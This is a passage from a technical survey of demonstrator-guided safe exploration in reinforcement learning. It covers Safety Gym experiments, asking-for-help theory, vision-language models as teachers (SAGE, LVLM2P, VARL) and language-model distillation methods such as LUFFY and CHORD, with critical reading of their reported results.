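The abstract gives an average improvement of more than 160 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on the humanoid, whose results varied widely between runs. The experiments also did not include a learner with an imitation loss, so they show that a demonstrator's control can speed up learning without such a loss, but not that it works better than using one.

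When exploration can cause harm, starting under the demonstrator's full control is safer than kickstarting, provided that the demonstrator is safe. The later stages are riskier because α rises on a fixed schedule. Mixing two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one. For example, if one action steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average can steer straight into it.

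## A policy trained for safety as demonstrator

Most of the demonstrators discussed so far could already do the task, and any caution they showed was a by-product. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) instead trained a demonstrator to move around within safety limits before it had any task. They then trained a learner on the real task, with an imitation term pulling it toward the demonstrator's behavior. They measured harm throughout training, so the study directly tests whether such a demonstrator prevents harmful exploration.

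### Safety before the task

The tasks come from Safety Gym, where a robot has to drive to a goal past hazards and vases. Every step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost per episode stays below a set limit, so a few unsafe steps are acceptable.

The demonstrator trains first, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents don't matter. It receives the costs but no reward for reaching a goal. If it were trained only for safety, it could stand still, which would teach a learner nothing about how to move around. Yang and colleagues therefore reward it for the distance it covers at each step and for varying its actions. When they rewarded only variety, the demonstrator was also safe but explored a smaller area, and its learner needed more experience to find a good policy.

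The training algorithm is SAC with an adaptive penalty for harm. The policy maximises

Q_r(s, a) − β · Q_c(s, a)

plus a bonus for randomness. Q_r is the expected future reward, Q_c is the expected future cost, and β is a safety multiplier that rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Yang and colleagues prove that a demonstrator that is safe in its own training is also safe in the real task if the available actions are the same, the real task's cost limit is at least as high, and future costs depend only on what the demonstrator can observe. In the experiments, the demonstrator lacked only the sensor readings for the goal. The proof would not cover a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one.

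### A weight tied to the learner's own safety

The learner trains with the same algorithm, but its reward at each step becomes

r + β · log π_D(a|s)

where π_D(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator would have taken action a. The usual imitation loss, −log π(a_D|s), does the reverse and scores the demonstrator's action under the learner's probabilities. Together with the bonus for randomness, the new term acts as a penalty on the reverse KL. Because it is part of the reward, the critic passes it back to earlier steps, and the learner also avoids states in which it would later have to act unlike the demonstrator.

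Suppose the demonstrator, near a hazard, turns away with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. The learner's penalty is therefore 2.2 higher for driving on than for turning away when β = 1, but only 0.02 higher when β = 0.01.

The imitation weight is the learner's safety multiplier, so unlike a weight on a fixed schedule, it shrinks only once the learner's expected cost is within the limit. However, the expected cost is estimated by a critic that has to learn from costs the robot has already incurred. At the start of training, the weight therefore does not reliably reflect how dangerous the learner is.

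### When the demonstrator acts

Yang and colleagues tried two rules for letting the demonstrator control the robot. Under *linear decay*, the demonstrator starts with full control and its share falls steadily to zero. Under *control switch*, the learner starts every episode, and the demonstrator takes over after the first unsafe step and keeps control until the episode ends. The method limits the bias from this off-policy data by using importance weights clipped between 0.1 and 2.

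Control switch cannot prevent the first unsafe step of an episode, because that step triggers the takeover. In the strip game, the learner would fall into the pit and the game would end before the demonstrator could act. The rule is suitable only where people can tolerate small amounts of harm.

### Costs during training

The experiments used three environments, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 10 runs per method.

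| Environment | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 hazard | Robot's start only | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Goal as well | 8 |
| Dynamic | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Goal and obstacles as well | 25 |

With control switch, the method stayed within the limit throughout training in all three environments. With linear decay, it did not stay within the limit in the two harder ones. CPO and SAC with an adaptive penalty, both trained from scratch, broke the limit early in the first two environments and never became safe in the third. Pre-training them on the demonstrator's task did not keep them safe either, which supports Saunders and colleagues' warning that later reinforcement learning can undo a safe start.

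EGPO was the only other method that stayed safe throughout. Its demonstrator had trained on the real task, so EGPO earned high rewards from the beginning, but its learner never became safe by itself. The comparison is unfair to EGPO in one respect, because Yang and colleagues replaced its limit on takeovers with their cost limit and stopped minimising takeovers. Peng and colleagues had already found that EGPO's learner fails without a limit on takeovers.

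"Safe" here means a low average cost. In the dynamic environment, a robot could take 24 unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe. The results also exclude accidents during the demonstrator's own training. Yang and colleagues argue that one demonstrator can serve many later tasks, so it doesn't have to be trained again for each one. This argument is reasonable if the training accidents happen in a simulator, but less so if they happen in a laboratory with real equipment.

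### Separating the loss from the takeovers

In the static environment, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

| Who acts during training | Imitation weight | Cost during training | Finished learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, then demonstrator after first cost | Follows β | Within limit | Safe, high reward |
| Learner only | Follows β | Over limit early on | Similar |
| Demonstrator only | Follows β | Within limit | Not both safe and optimal |
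| Learner, then demonstrator after first cost | Fixed or declining | Within limit | Slower to reach high reward |

The takeovers kept early training within the limit. The imitation term alone was not enough, even in the easiest environment and with a demonstrator trained specifically for safety. The learner still had to choose its own actions some of the time, probably because the demonstrator has no information about the goal and rarely visits the states that matter for reaching it.

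Changing how the imitation weight varied affected the speed of learning but not safety during training. No run kept the takeovers but removed the imitation term, so the experiment does not show how much the term contributed to the trained learner's safety.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) reports a similar split. An agent that used a safe policy only through a penalty in its policy update broke the constraints less often than an unguided agent, but still broke them consistently early in training. Two agents that used the safe policy at a higher level stayed safe throughout.

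### Earlier takeovers

Recent methods mostly improve the timing of takeovers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, brought the same imitation term to simulated lane changes on a motorway. Their cost is a graded measure of how closely the car follows or leads other vehicles:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))

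At 20 metres per second, the cost is 0 for a gap of 24 metres or more and 0.25 for a gap of 18 metres. The demonstrator takes over once the cost passes a threshold, so it can respond to a short gap before a crash.

The threshold rises when the demonstrator's recent share of the driving is below a target, on the assumption that the learner has become safer. But a higher threshold itself reduces the demonstrator's share, which raises the threshold again. The rule could therefore keep raising the threshold, up to a preset maximum, and so reduce protection for a learner that has stopped improving.

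Huang and colleagues report a 75 per cent lower crash ratio and a 6.9 per cent higher average speed than PPO with an adaptive penalty. These figures compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the imitation term. Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the return of the combined driving can be from the demonstrator's, but they do not claim that the combined driving satisfies the safety limit. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a learner that gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, the bound is too loose to be useful unless takeovers remove more than 99.7 per cent of the difference between the two policies.

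*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses no imitation loss. Before each step, its method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and the safe policy acts from then on. If the total is below the limit, the learner takes the action, and otherwise the safe policy acts. With a limit of 5 and a cost of 2 so far, ignoring discounting, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5 and block one with an estimate of 3.5.

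The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment and includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The learner practises inside this model, where an episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from that point. This encourages it to find a safe route that earns more than the safe policy would, and stops it from getting credit for more reward than the safe policy could earn after taking over.

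Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode of training stays within the limit on expected cost. The proof requires a policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. In practice, they use neural networks that only approximate these conditions, but the highest cost recorded during training still stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, the learner roughly doubled the safe policy's reward over five runs and stayed within the limit throughout. The guarantee covers total expected cost, so it does not rule out reaching a particular disastrous state.

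### The theory of asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that starts without a safe policy or a model but can ask a demonstrator, called a mentor in the paper, for help. At each step, the learner either chooses its own action or asks and takes the demonstrator's. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so a 99.9 per cent chance at every step leaves only a 37 per cent chance over 1,000 steps.

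The *regret* is the demonstrator's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

Being able to ask the demonstrator for help does not by itself keep a learner safe. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in any section where it has never asked. With 10,000 sections and a risk of at most 1 in 20,000 from each wrong action, a learner that has asked in only a few sections has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving a million steps, even though the demonstrator is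 never at risk. They prove that any learner that asks on a share of steps approaching 0 has a worst-case regret that approaches 1.

The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, the demonstrator's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be somewhat random. The second assumption is *local generalisation*:

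|μ(x, π_D(x)) − μ(x, π_D(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here π_D(x) is the demonstrator's action in situation x, and L is a constant. If two situations are close together, the right action for one is nearly as safe in the other.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and asks at random times to find out which ones match the demonstrator. At every other step, one candidate proposes an action. The learner takes it only if the demonstrator has already recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. If n numbers describe a situation, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

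regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the regret is 0.52 and the learner asks about 720,000 questions. The theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so it does not give a practical limit on the number of questions for a robot. Regret also compares the learner with its demonstrator, so a learner with a reckless demonstrator can have low regret and still cause a catastrophe.

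*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to tasks in which actions change later states, some changes are permanent, and the learner never restarts. The learner also has to earn reward. Its average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's, while the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches 0.

### Why the answer must come first

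Both results require the learner to receive the demonstrator's answer before it acts. Plaut and colleagues call a learner *query-agnostic* if its action does not depend on the answer from the same step. Query-agnostic learners are acceptable in ordinary online learning because they can make up for a mistake later.

The delay matters when mistakes are fatal. Suppose a demonstrator always moves left or always moves right, the learner doesn't know which, and the other direction is always fatal. This case satisfies local generalisation and has only two possible demonstrators. A learner that asks once before its first move is safe for the rest of the task. If the answer arrives after the move, no strategy can guarantee better than a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first step.

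A learner that relies only on a plain imitation loss is query-agnostic. The loss may provide the demonstrator's action in every state the learner visits, far more advice than the theorem needs, but the advice affects only later updates. In the 2025 proof, the total added risk is at most L · ε · R, where R bounds the number of wrong choices by the underlying learning algorithm and ε is the distance beyond which the learner asks. The factor ε appears because the learner gets an answer before acting in any unfamiliar situation, where a single wrong choice can be fatal without that answer.

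Earlier recordings can help if they cover similar states, but a plain imitation loss doesn't test whether they do. Control switch also brings in the demonstrator only after the first cost, which is too late to prevent it. SOOPER checks each proposed action beforehand, while human drivers have to notice the danger and react in time.

### What a copied action leaves out

Even advice that arrives in time does not show how bad the alternative would have been. A person might steer a robot around a puddle and around a child. The imitation loss does not measure the harm avoided, so the robot gets the same training signal in both cases. If a shortcut later earns more reward, imitation gives the robot no stronger reason to avoid the child than to avoid the puddle.

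Action probabilities do not fully solve this problem. Yang and colleagues' demonstrator was rewarded during training for covering ground, so it probably assigns low probability to both stopping and entering a hazard. The imitation term would then discourage both, and would do so most strongly when the learner is least safe and stopping might be wise.

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards behind a demonstrator's behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same route past a cliff, because a person would avoid both a small loss and a deadly one. To tell such rewards apart, Hanslope and Aitchison looked at how carefully the demonstrator acts.

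The test used a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes went in a random direction. The demonstrator could choose a level of care, c. The intended move happened with probability 1 − 2^(−c), but higher values of c carried a larger penalty.

The choice of c indicates how serious a fall would be. Suppose every failed move leads over the cliff and each level of care takes away one point. Raising c by one halves the risk, so a rational demonstrator stops raising it when the next halving would save less than a point. Choosing level 4 implies that a fall loses between 16 and 32 points, and choosing level 10 implies a loss of between 1,024 and 2,048, though the route could be the same in both cases.

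An existing method that had no information about how much care the player took located the cliff and the goal from 10,000 simulated games, but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Hanslope and Aitchison's method, which used that information, recovered the severity of the penalty from 100 simulated games. One author then played 10 games, holding a key down longer to take more care. The rewards inferred from these games varied considerably but still captured how severe a fall was.

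The comparison does not isolate the effect of care, because the older method used a different algorithm and a grid without random moves. The new method for simulated games also selected the rewards that favoured the demonstrator's choices by the widest margin, up to a preset maximum of 1,000, so the size of the inferred penalty may partly depend on that maximum. In the game, the player set the level of care explicitly. For a real robot, Hanslope and Aitchison suggest judging care by the speed of a person's movements, but people also slow down when they are tired or unsure what to do.

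## Vision-language models as demonstrators

A demonstrator trained for safety needs its own training run, in a place where accidents don't matter. A *vision-language model* (VLM), a large network that takes in images and text and outputs text, can give advice without such a run. It can suggest a move from a picture of a maze it has never seen and a note that orange squares are lava. But it is slow, every call costs money or uses computing time, and it doesn't learn from its mistakes. Researchers have therefore used VLMs to teach a small network, which then acts without them.

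### Copying a model's action probabilities

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started with a language model that could read but not see. Their learner moved around grid rooms looking for a key to the exit. For each step of its games, the model received a description of the room in words and chose among five ready-made skills: explore, go to, pick up, drop and open. A separate policy turned each skill into single moves. The demonstrator's probability for an action is therefore

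π_D(a|s) = Σ_k P(k|s) · π_k(a|s)

where P(k|s) is the probability that the model picks skill k and π_k is the policy for that skill. The imitation loss measures the distance between π_D and the learner's policy. Its weight falls steadily, stays at a low constant for a while, and then drops to zero.

One way to estimate P(k|s) was to ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. If six of ten answers are the red key and four are the blue key, the two choices get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The other way was to read off the probabilities the model assigned to the words of each answer. In a task with two usable exits, learning was faster with either method than with copying a single answer, and neither method was clearly better.

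The learner outperformed the model where the model got the rules wrong. In a room with a red key, a blue key and a blue door, the model could suggest the red key, although only the blue key opens the door. The model alone averaged a return of 0.52 on this task, and the learner reached 0.77. Zhou and colleagues also list walking into lava among the model's errors, and one of their four grid tasks included lava. They report returns and success rates in test games, but not how often the learner walked into lava during training.

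In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a picture instead of a description. Their method, *LVLM2P*, asks the model where the learner and its target are, then asks it to write out a probability for each action. The loss is the forward KL divergence between these probabilities and the learner's policy.

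In one example, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to turning left, 0.05 to turning right and 0.15 to going forward. For an untrained learner with λ and the step size set to 1, the update raises the score of "left" by 0.47 and lowers "right" by 0.28 and "forward" by 0.18. If the learner copied only the top answer, "left" would gain 0.67 and the other two would lose 0.33 each. Learning from the written probabilities therefore does less damage if going forward was correct. It also led to better results than learning from the top answer alone in LavaGap, where the learner has to find the one gap in a wall of lava.

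Across four tasks, PPO learners with this loss needed 2.56 times fewer samples on average. The best λ was 0.01, and success fell as λ rose beyond 1. But the vision-language model alone succeeded in about 96 per cent of games, so the experiment mostly tested how fast PPO can learn from good advice rather than how well it tolerates bad advice.

The probabilities a model writes down may also contradict its reasoning. Bonetta and colleagues give an example from a card game in which the model's reasoning reached the correct move, but the model then assigned that move a probability of 0.2 and an illegal move 0.8.

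### How SAGE works

Bonetta and colleagues' own method, *SAGE* (September 2026), asks the model for a single action, and only when the learner is uncertain. The learner is a small image network trained with PPO. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The learner computes the entropy of its policy and divides it by the logarithm of the number of actions, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
2. If the result is above a threshold, the model sees the current image, and its suggested action replaces the learner's. Otherwise the learner acts for itself.
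3. The program stores the model's answer. If the learner is uncertain in an identical state later, the program reuses the answer without a new call.

The threshold was 0.75 in most tasks. If there are four actions and the remaining probability is spread evenly, a learner with this threshold stops asking once it gives one action a probability of about 65 per cent. At a threshold of 0.25, it keeps asking until that probability reaches about 93 per cent.

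To avoid the off-policy mismatch, PPO changes the policy using only the learner's own actions, while the critic trains on everything. Advised steps change the policy through an imitation loss:

L_IM = −w · log π(a_D|s), where w = min(exp(A/τ), 20)

The temperature τ is 0.5. An advised action that turned out as expected (A = 0) gets a weight of 1, one with an advantage of 0.5 gets 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.14.

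The weight never reaches zero, so the learner still copies an action that led to disaster, though more weakly. TADPO, the off-road driving method of Wu and colleagues, gives such an action no weight. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) gives a negative weight to any demonstrator action that lowers the learner's expected reward, which pushes the learner away from that action. All three rules depend on an accurate estimate of how the action turned out.

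Using entropy to decide when to ask for help has the same weaknesses as using Da Silva and colleagues' uncertainty measure. The learner can waste calls on harmless choices, and it gets no help when it is confidently wrong.

### Results with different demonstrators

Bonetta and colleagues did three training runs of 100,000 steps on each of six tasks. In FrozenLake, the learner crosses an icy grid with holes, on a new map every game. In EZPoints, it builds a formula equal to 12 from two playing cards, one symbol at a time, and is penalized for illegal symbols. In CardMaze, it must correctly match a card's suit five times in a row. Fetch, GoToDoor and LavaGap are navigation tasks in grid rooms.

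The learners received advice from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma3-27B, as well as from a rule-based program that plays correctly and a source of random advice. The best possible score is 10 in EZPoints and at most 1 in the other games. The learners' scores come from test games played without advice.

| Who plays | FrozenLake | EZPoints | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
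| Learner without demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.945 |
| Qwen alone | 0.117 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| Learner taught by Qwen | 0.103 | 0 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
| Gemma alone | 0 | −3.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner taught by Gemma | 0.127 | 10 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Learner taught by rule-based program | 0.697 | 10 | 0.663 | 0.456 | 0.268 | 0.945 |
| Learner taught at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0 |

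Each learner's reported score is the average of the highest scores its runs reached, which overstates the performance of runs that did well briefly and then got worse.

Qwen's advice helped most clearly on CardMaze. The gains on Fetch and GoToDoor were small, and on Fetch Qwen itself played much better than the learner it taught. On CardMaze, learners taught by the rule-based program did worse than those taught by either model. Bonetta and colleagues suggest that the program's unvarying advice made the learner overfit, but the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 0.574) is what two successful runs and one complete failure would produce. When they extended training to 5 million steps, learners taught by the program scored 1 on CardMaze, 10 on EZPoints and 0.997 on FrozenLake, while unguided learners stayed near 0 on all three. On these tasks, advice determined whether the learner found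 the reward at all, as well as how soon.

SAGE called Qwen on between 1.2 per cent (EZPoints) and 13.3 per cent (CardMaze) of steps, mostly early in training. LVLM2P would have needed a call at every step. But SAGE's rates exclude steps where it reused a stored answer, so Qwen may have controlled the learner for a much larger share of steps.

A seventh task, the simulated household ALFWorld, was too slow for full runs. After 40,000 steps, the learner taught by Gemma scored 0.150, compared with 0.111 for an unguided learner. The taught learner called Gemma on 26.9 per cent of steps.

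### How a bad player can teach well

Gemma scored −3.4 on EZPoints when it played alone, far below Qwen, yet all three learners it taught reached the maximum of 10. None of those taught by Qwen scored above 0.

A model playing alone has to get an entire formula right. With a 7 and a 5, this takes four correct choices in a row: 7, +, 5 and =. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time at each step, for example, it would complete about 13 per cent (0.6⁴) of its formulas, incur penalties for illegal symbols in many of the others, and never improve.

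A learner can still benefit from a demonstrator at 13 per cent. The unguided learner's score of 0 suggests that it avoided the penalties but never found a formula, much like the Pommerman players that never placed a bomb. Once the model's advice produces an occasional formula worth 10 points, PPO can reinforce the actions that led to it. Copying the model can also help on its own. If the correct symbol is the model's most common choice at every step, a learner that settles on the most common choice gets all four right.

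This works only if the mistakes are scattered. A model that always left out the equals sign would get nearly every symbol right and never earn a reward. Such an error could explain why learners trained on Qwen's demonstrations learned nothing, although the experiments didn't test for this.

In FrozenLake, Gemma scored 0 on its own because it failed to complete the long route, but it often proposed sensible moves towards the goal, and its learner learned something from them. The weak planner in Pommerman was similarly useful because its individual moves were better than its results. In the grid rooms, Gemma often got the effects of actions wrong and made little progress, and its learners did worse than unguided ones.

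A model's score as a player is therefore a poor guide to its value as a demonstrator. The share of states in which its suggestion is correct would probably be a better guide, and is also easier to measure before training, at least where somebody can check the suggestions.

### Removing parts of the loss

Bonetta and colleagues then removed the advantage weight, so that the learner copied all advice equally. In another version, they removed the imitation loss but still let the demonstrator act.

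| Version | FrozenLake | EZPoints | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, weighted copying | 0.103 | 0 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
| Qwen, plain copying | 0.180 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Qwen, no imitation loss | 0 | −2.41 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Rule-based program, weighted copying | 0.697 | 10 | 0.663 | 0.456 | 0.268 | 0.945 |
| Rule-based program, no imitation loss | 0 | −3.04 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

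Without the imitation loss, learning collapsed even when a program always gave correct advice. On LavaGap, the learner's score fell from 0.945 to 0, although an unguided learner solves that task easily.

This happens because of how SAGE divides its experience. PPO ignores advised steps, so without the imitation loss they have no direct effect on the policy. Whenever the learner is uncertain, the program acts, and the learner is just as uncertain the next time. In the test games, the learner then has to act alone in the states where it never trained. The result shows that SAGE needs its imitation loss, but it does not show that every method with takeovers needs one. Da Silva and colleagues' learner in Pong trained on advised steps as ordinary experience and did better with advice than without.

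An earlier version of SAGE had no imitation loss. Merler, Bonetta and Magnini (2025), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, tested it on FrozenLake and reported steadier learning than with PPO and fewer queries as the learner grew more confident. The later results show that falling query numbers are weak evidence of learning, because a policy can become more confident without getting better at the task.

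The advantage weight made no consistent difference. Weighted and plain copying differed by no more than the variation between runs, and plain copying did better on two tasks. Bonetta and colleagues note that the critic's estimates carry little information before the first success, so the weights start close to 1. By the time the critic can distinguish good advice from bad, the learner seldom requests any.

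The method was more sensitive to its other settings. On CardMaze, it scored 0.663 with an overall imitation weight of 0.5, 1 with a weight of 1, and 0.8 with a weight of 2, although a single failure among the three runs could explain either of the lower scores. Entropy thresholds between about 0.05 and 0.45 worked well on that task. The other five tasks used 0.75, which is outside this range, so a new task may need several training runs to find a suitable threshold, and chance can affect the result of each run.

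### Worse than no help

In five of the six tasks, PPO alone scored so low that bad advice could barely lower the score. In the sixth, LavaGap, touching the lava ends the game with a reward of 0, and PPO alone reached 0.945. Advice from Qwen lowered this to 0.688, and advice from Gemma or a random source lowered it to 0. Using Qwen in other ways lowered it further than Qwen's advice did, to 0 with LVLM2P or DAgger and to 0.190 when the reward came from Qwen's preferences between pairs of transitions.

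Under SAGE's rules, a learner can have trouble unlearning bad advice. An untrained learner is uncertain everywhere, so at first the model makes nearly all the moves and the learner copies them. As it copies, its entropy falls below the threshold and the queries stop, but the wrong habit remains. To drop the habit, the learner has to shift probability to other actions, which can push its entropy back above the threshold. The program then takes over again and repeats the stored answer, which restores the habit. The advantage weight should weaken this cycle, but only if the critic has trained on better outcomes, and a learner with an average of 0 had found none.

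These scores are the best test results of trained policies. Nobody reports how often a learner touched the lava during training, although a count would have been easy to keep because touching it ends the game. Given Gemma's trouble with the actions, its learners may have scored 0 by turning in circles until time ran out. Qwen's advice could have prevented some early deaths and still produced a worse player, or it could have led the learner into the lava.

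Lee and colleagues got the opposite result on LavaGap with LVLM2P. Their PPO learner reached an average return of 0.91 after 5,260 samples, about half as many as it needed without Gemini's help. Gemini received a full view of the grid and rarely failed, while Qwen scored only 0.083 when acting alone in Bonetta and colleagues' tests. The quality of the advice is the most obvious difference between the two studies, but it may not fully explain the results because the prompts also differed.

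### Advice that the learner does not carry out

In SAGE, a dangerous suggestion can do damage both when the program carries it out and when the learner copies it. Several recent methods use suggestions only as examples for the learner to copy.

Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, trained a simulated robot arm with help from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that succeeded in about 40 per cent of attempts after training for these tasks. They queried it on at most a fifth of the steps. The model works at a slower rate than the learner, so the size of its movements may not suit the learner even when their direction is right. The imitation loss therefore compares only directions, using the same cosine formula as HACO's takeover cost. If the model moves the gripper 4 mm to the right and the learner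 moves it 1 mm to the right, the loss is 0, whereas the squared distance would be 9. The loss's weight shrinks as rewards improve and drops permanently to zero once the improvement passes a set level.

Over nine versions of the tasks, with six runs each, learners succeeded in 78.1 per cent of test games after a fixed amount of practice. PPO alone reached 34.2 per cent, and the same method with squared distance reached 35.3. In one pick-and-place task, however, squared distance led to 86.7 per cent success and direction alone to 39.1. Models that succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts also sped up learning, which again suggests that a demonstrator's success rate matters less than one might expect.

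The policy was trained entirely in simulation. On a real arm, it succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 pick-and-place trials, compared with 40 per cent for OpenVLA, although the policy got object positions from a separate detector.

*VLA-OPD* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its demonstrator, another vision-language-action model, gives action probabilities at every step of the learner's own attempts, even after the learner has gone off course. The paper warns that copying all of these probabilities can do harm when the demonstrator is uncertain, so it uses a mode-seeking loss, which makes the learner concentrate on the demonstrator's preferred actions.

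*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used far less advice. Its method, *VARL*, consulted OpenAI's GPT-5 in only three rounds, each covering 500 recent states, during up to 500,000 training steps. The learner imitated the stored answers through a loss with a weight of 10, and stopped using them after 30,000 steps in most tasks.

In tasks with a fixed list of actions, VARL switches off the imitation loss when the critic already rates the vision-language model's action highest, to keep the policy from becoming certain too quickly. Nair and colleagues' Q-filter does almost the reverse. If an accurate critic rates the model's action at 0.1 and another action at 0.9, the Q-filter switches the loss off, while VARL applies it at full weight. VARL's only protection against consistently bad advice is the cut-off.

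VARL learned faster than the same algorithm without advice, including on a real robot arm that reached for a target and pushed a cube. Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that VARL makes it feasible to train from scratch on real equipment. But the learner starts acting before any advice has arrived, so GPT-5's suggestions can't make the learner's first movements safe.

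## Stronger language models as demonstrators for language models

A language model can learn directly from a stronger one's output because both produce text. When a vision-language model teaches a small network, by contrast, a program has to translate its advice into moves. The language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the policy gives every possible next token a probability. A written solution is a recorded demonstration, and behaviour cloning on such solutions is called *supervised fine-tuning*. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if a program finds the right final answer in the learner's text and 0 otherwise.

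Many of these methods build on *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic. The learner attempts each question several times, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation.) If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so every token in a right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the learner learns nothing from the question.

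### LUFFY

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, filled this gap with LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the eight attempts with a solution from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. If the learner's seven attempts all fail, the group's average reward is 0.125 and R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875. If six succeed, its advantage is 0.125, and if all seven do, it is 0. The advantage therefore works as an imitation weight for each question that shrinks as the learner improves, without a schedule.

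R1's solutions are off-policy data, so LUFFY uses importance weighting. Yan and colleagues set R1's probability for every token to 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. The loss for a demonstrated token is then −A · π(a_D|s), and its gradient is π(a_D|s) times that of the usual imitation loss. As in TADPO, unlikely tokens therefore get little weight. With this loss, the learner mostly reinforced tokens it already favoured, and its entropy collapsed. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced π with

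f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

which rises steeply at low probabilities and so gives unfamiliar tokens more influence.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 45,000 problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
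| Cloning alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a plain imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY gained 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 in other subjects over reinforcement learning alone on the same data. The larger gains reported in the abstract, more than 6 points in both areas, are relative to earlier published methods. In mathematics, the plain imitation loss did worst, although a different imitation weight might have helped. Yan and colleagues observed that this loss made the learner imitate rigidly and write excessively long solutions.

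The experiment used only R1 solutions with a correct final answer, so it does not show how well LUFFY handles wrong ones. The formula suggests it would handle them well, since a wrong solution has a reward of 0. Its advantage is therefore never positive, and the learner never moves towards it. But a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the same weight as a sound one.

### CHORD

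Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, kept the imitation loss separate. Their method, CHORD, minimises

L = (1 − μ) · L_RL + μ · L_IM

which amounts to an imitation weight λ of μ/(1 − μ). Cloning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ is 1 at first and then drops to 0. One version of CHORD lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so λ falls from 9 to about 0.05.

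The other version keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by

φ = p · (1 − p)

where p is the learner's probability for that token. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Zhang and colleagues wanted to protect habits that already worked. When they cloned R1's solutions, the learner's accuracy first fell, because R1 writes very differently, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped as the learner overfitted.

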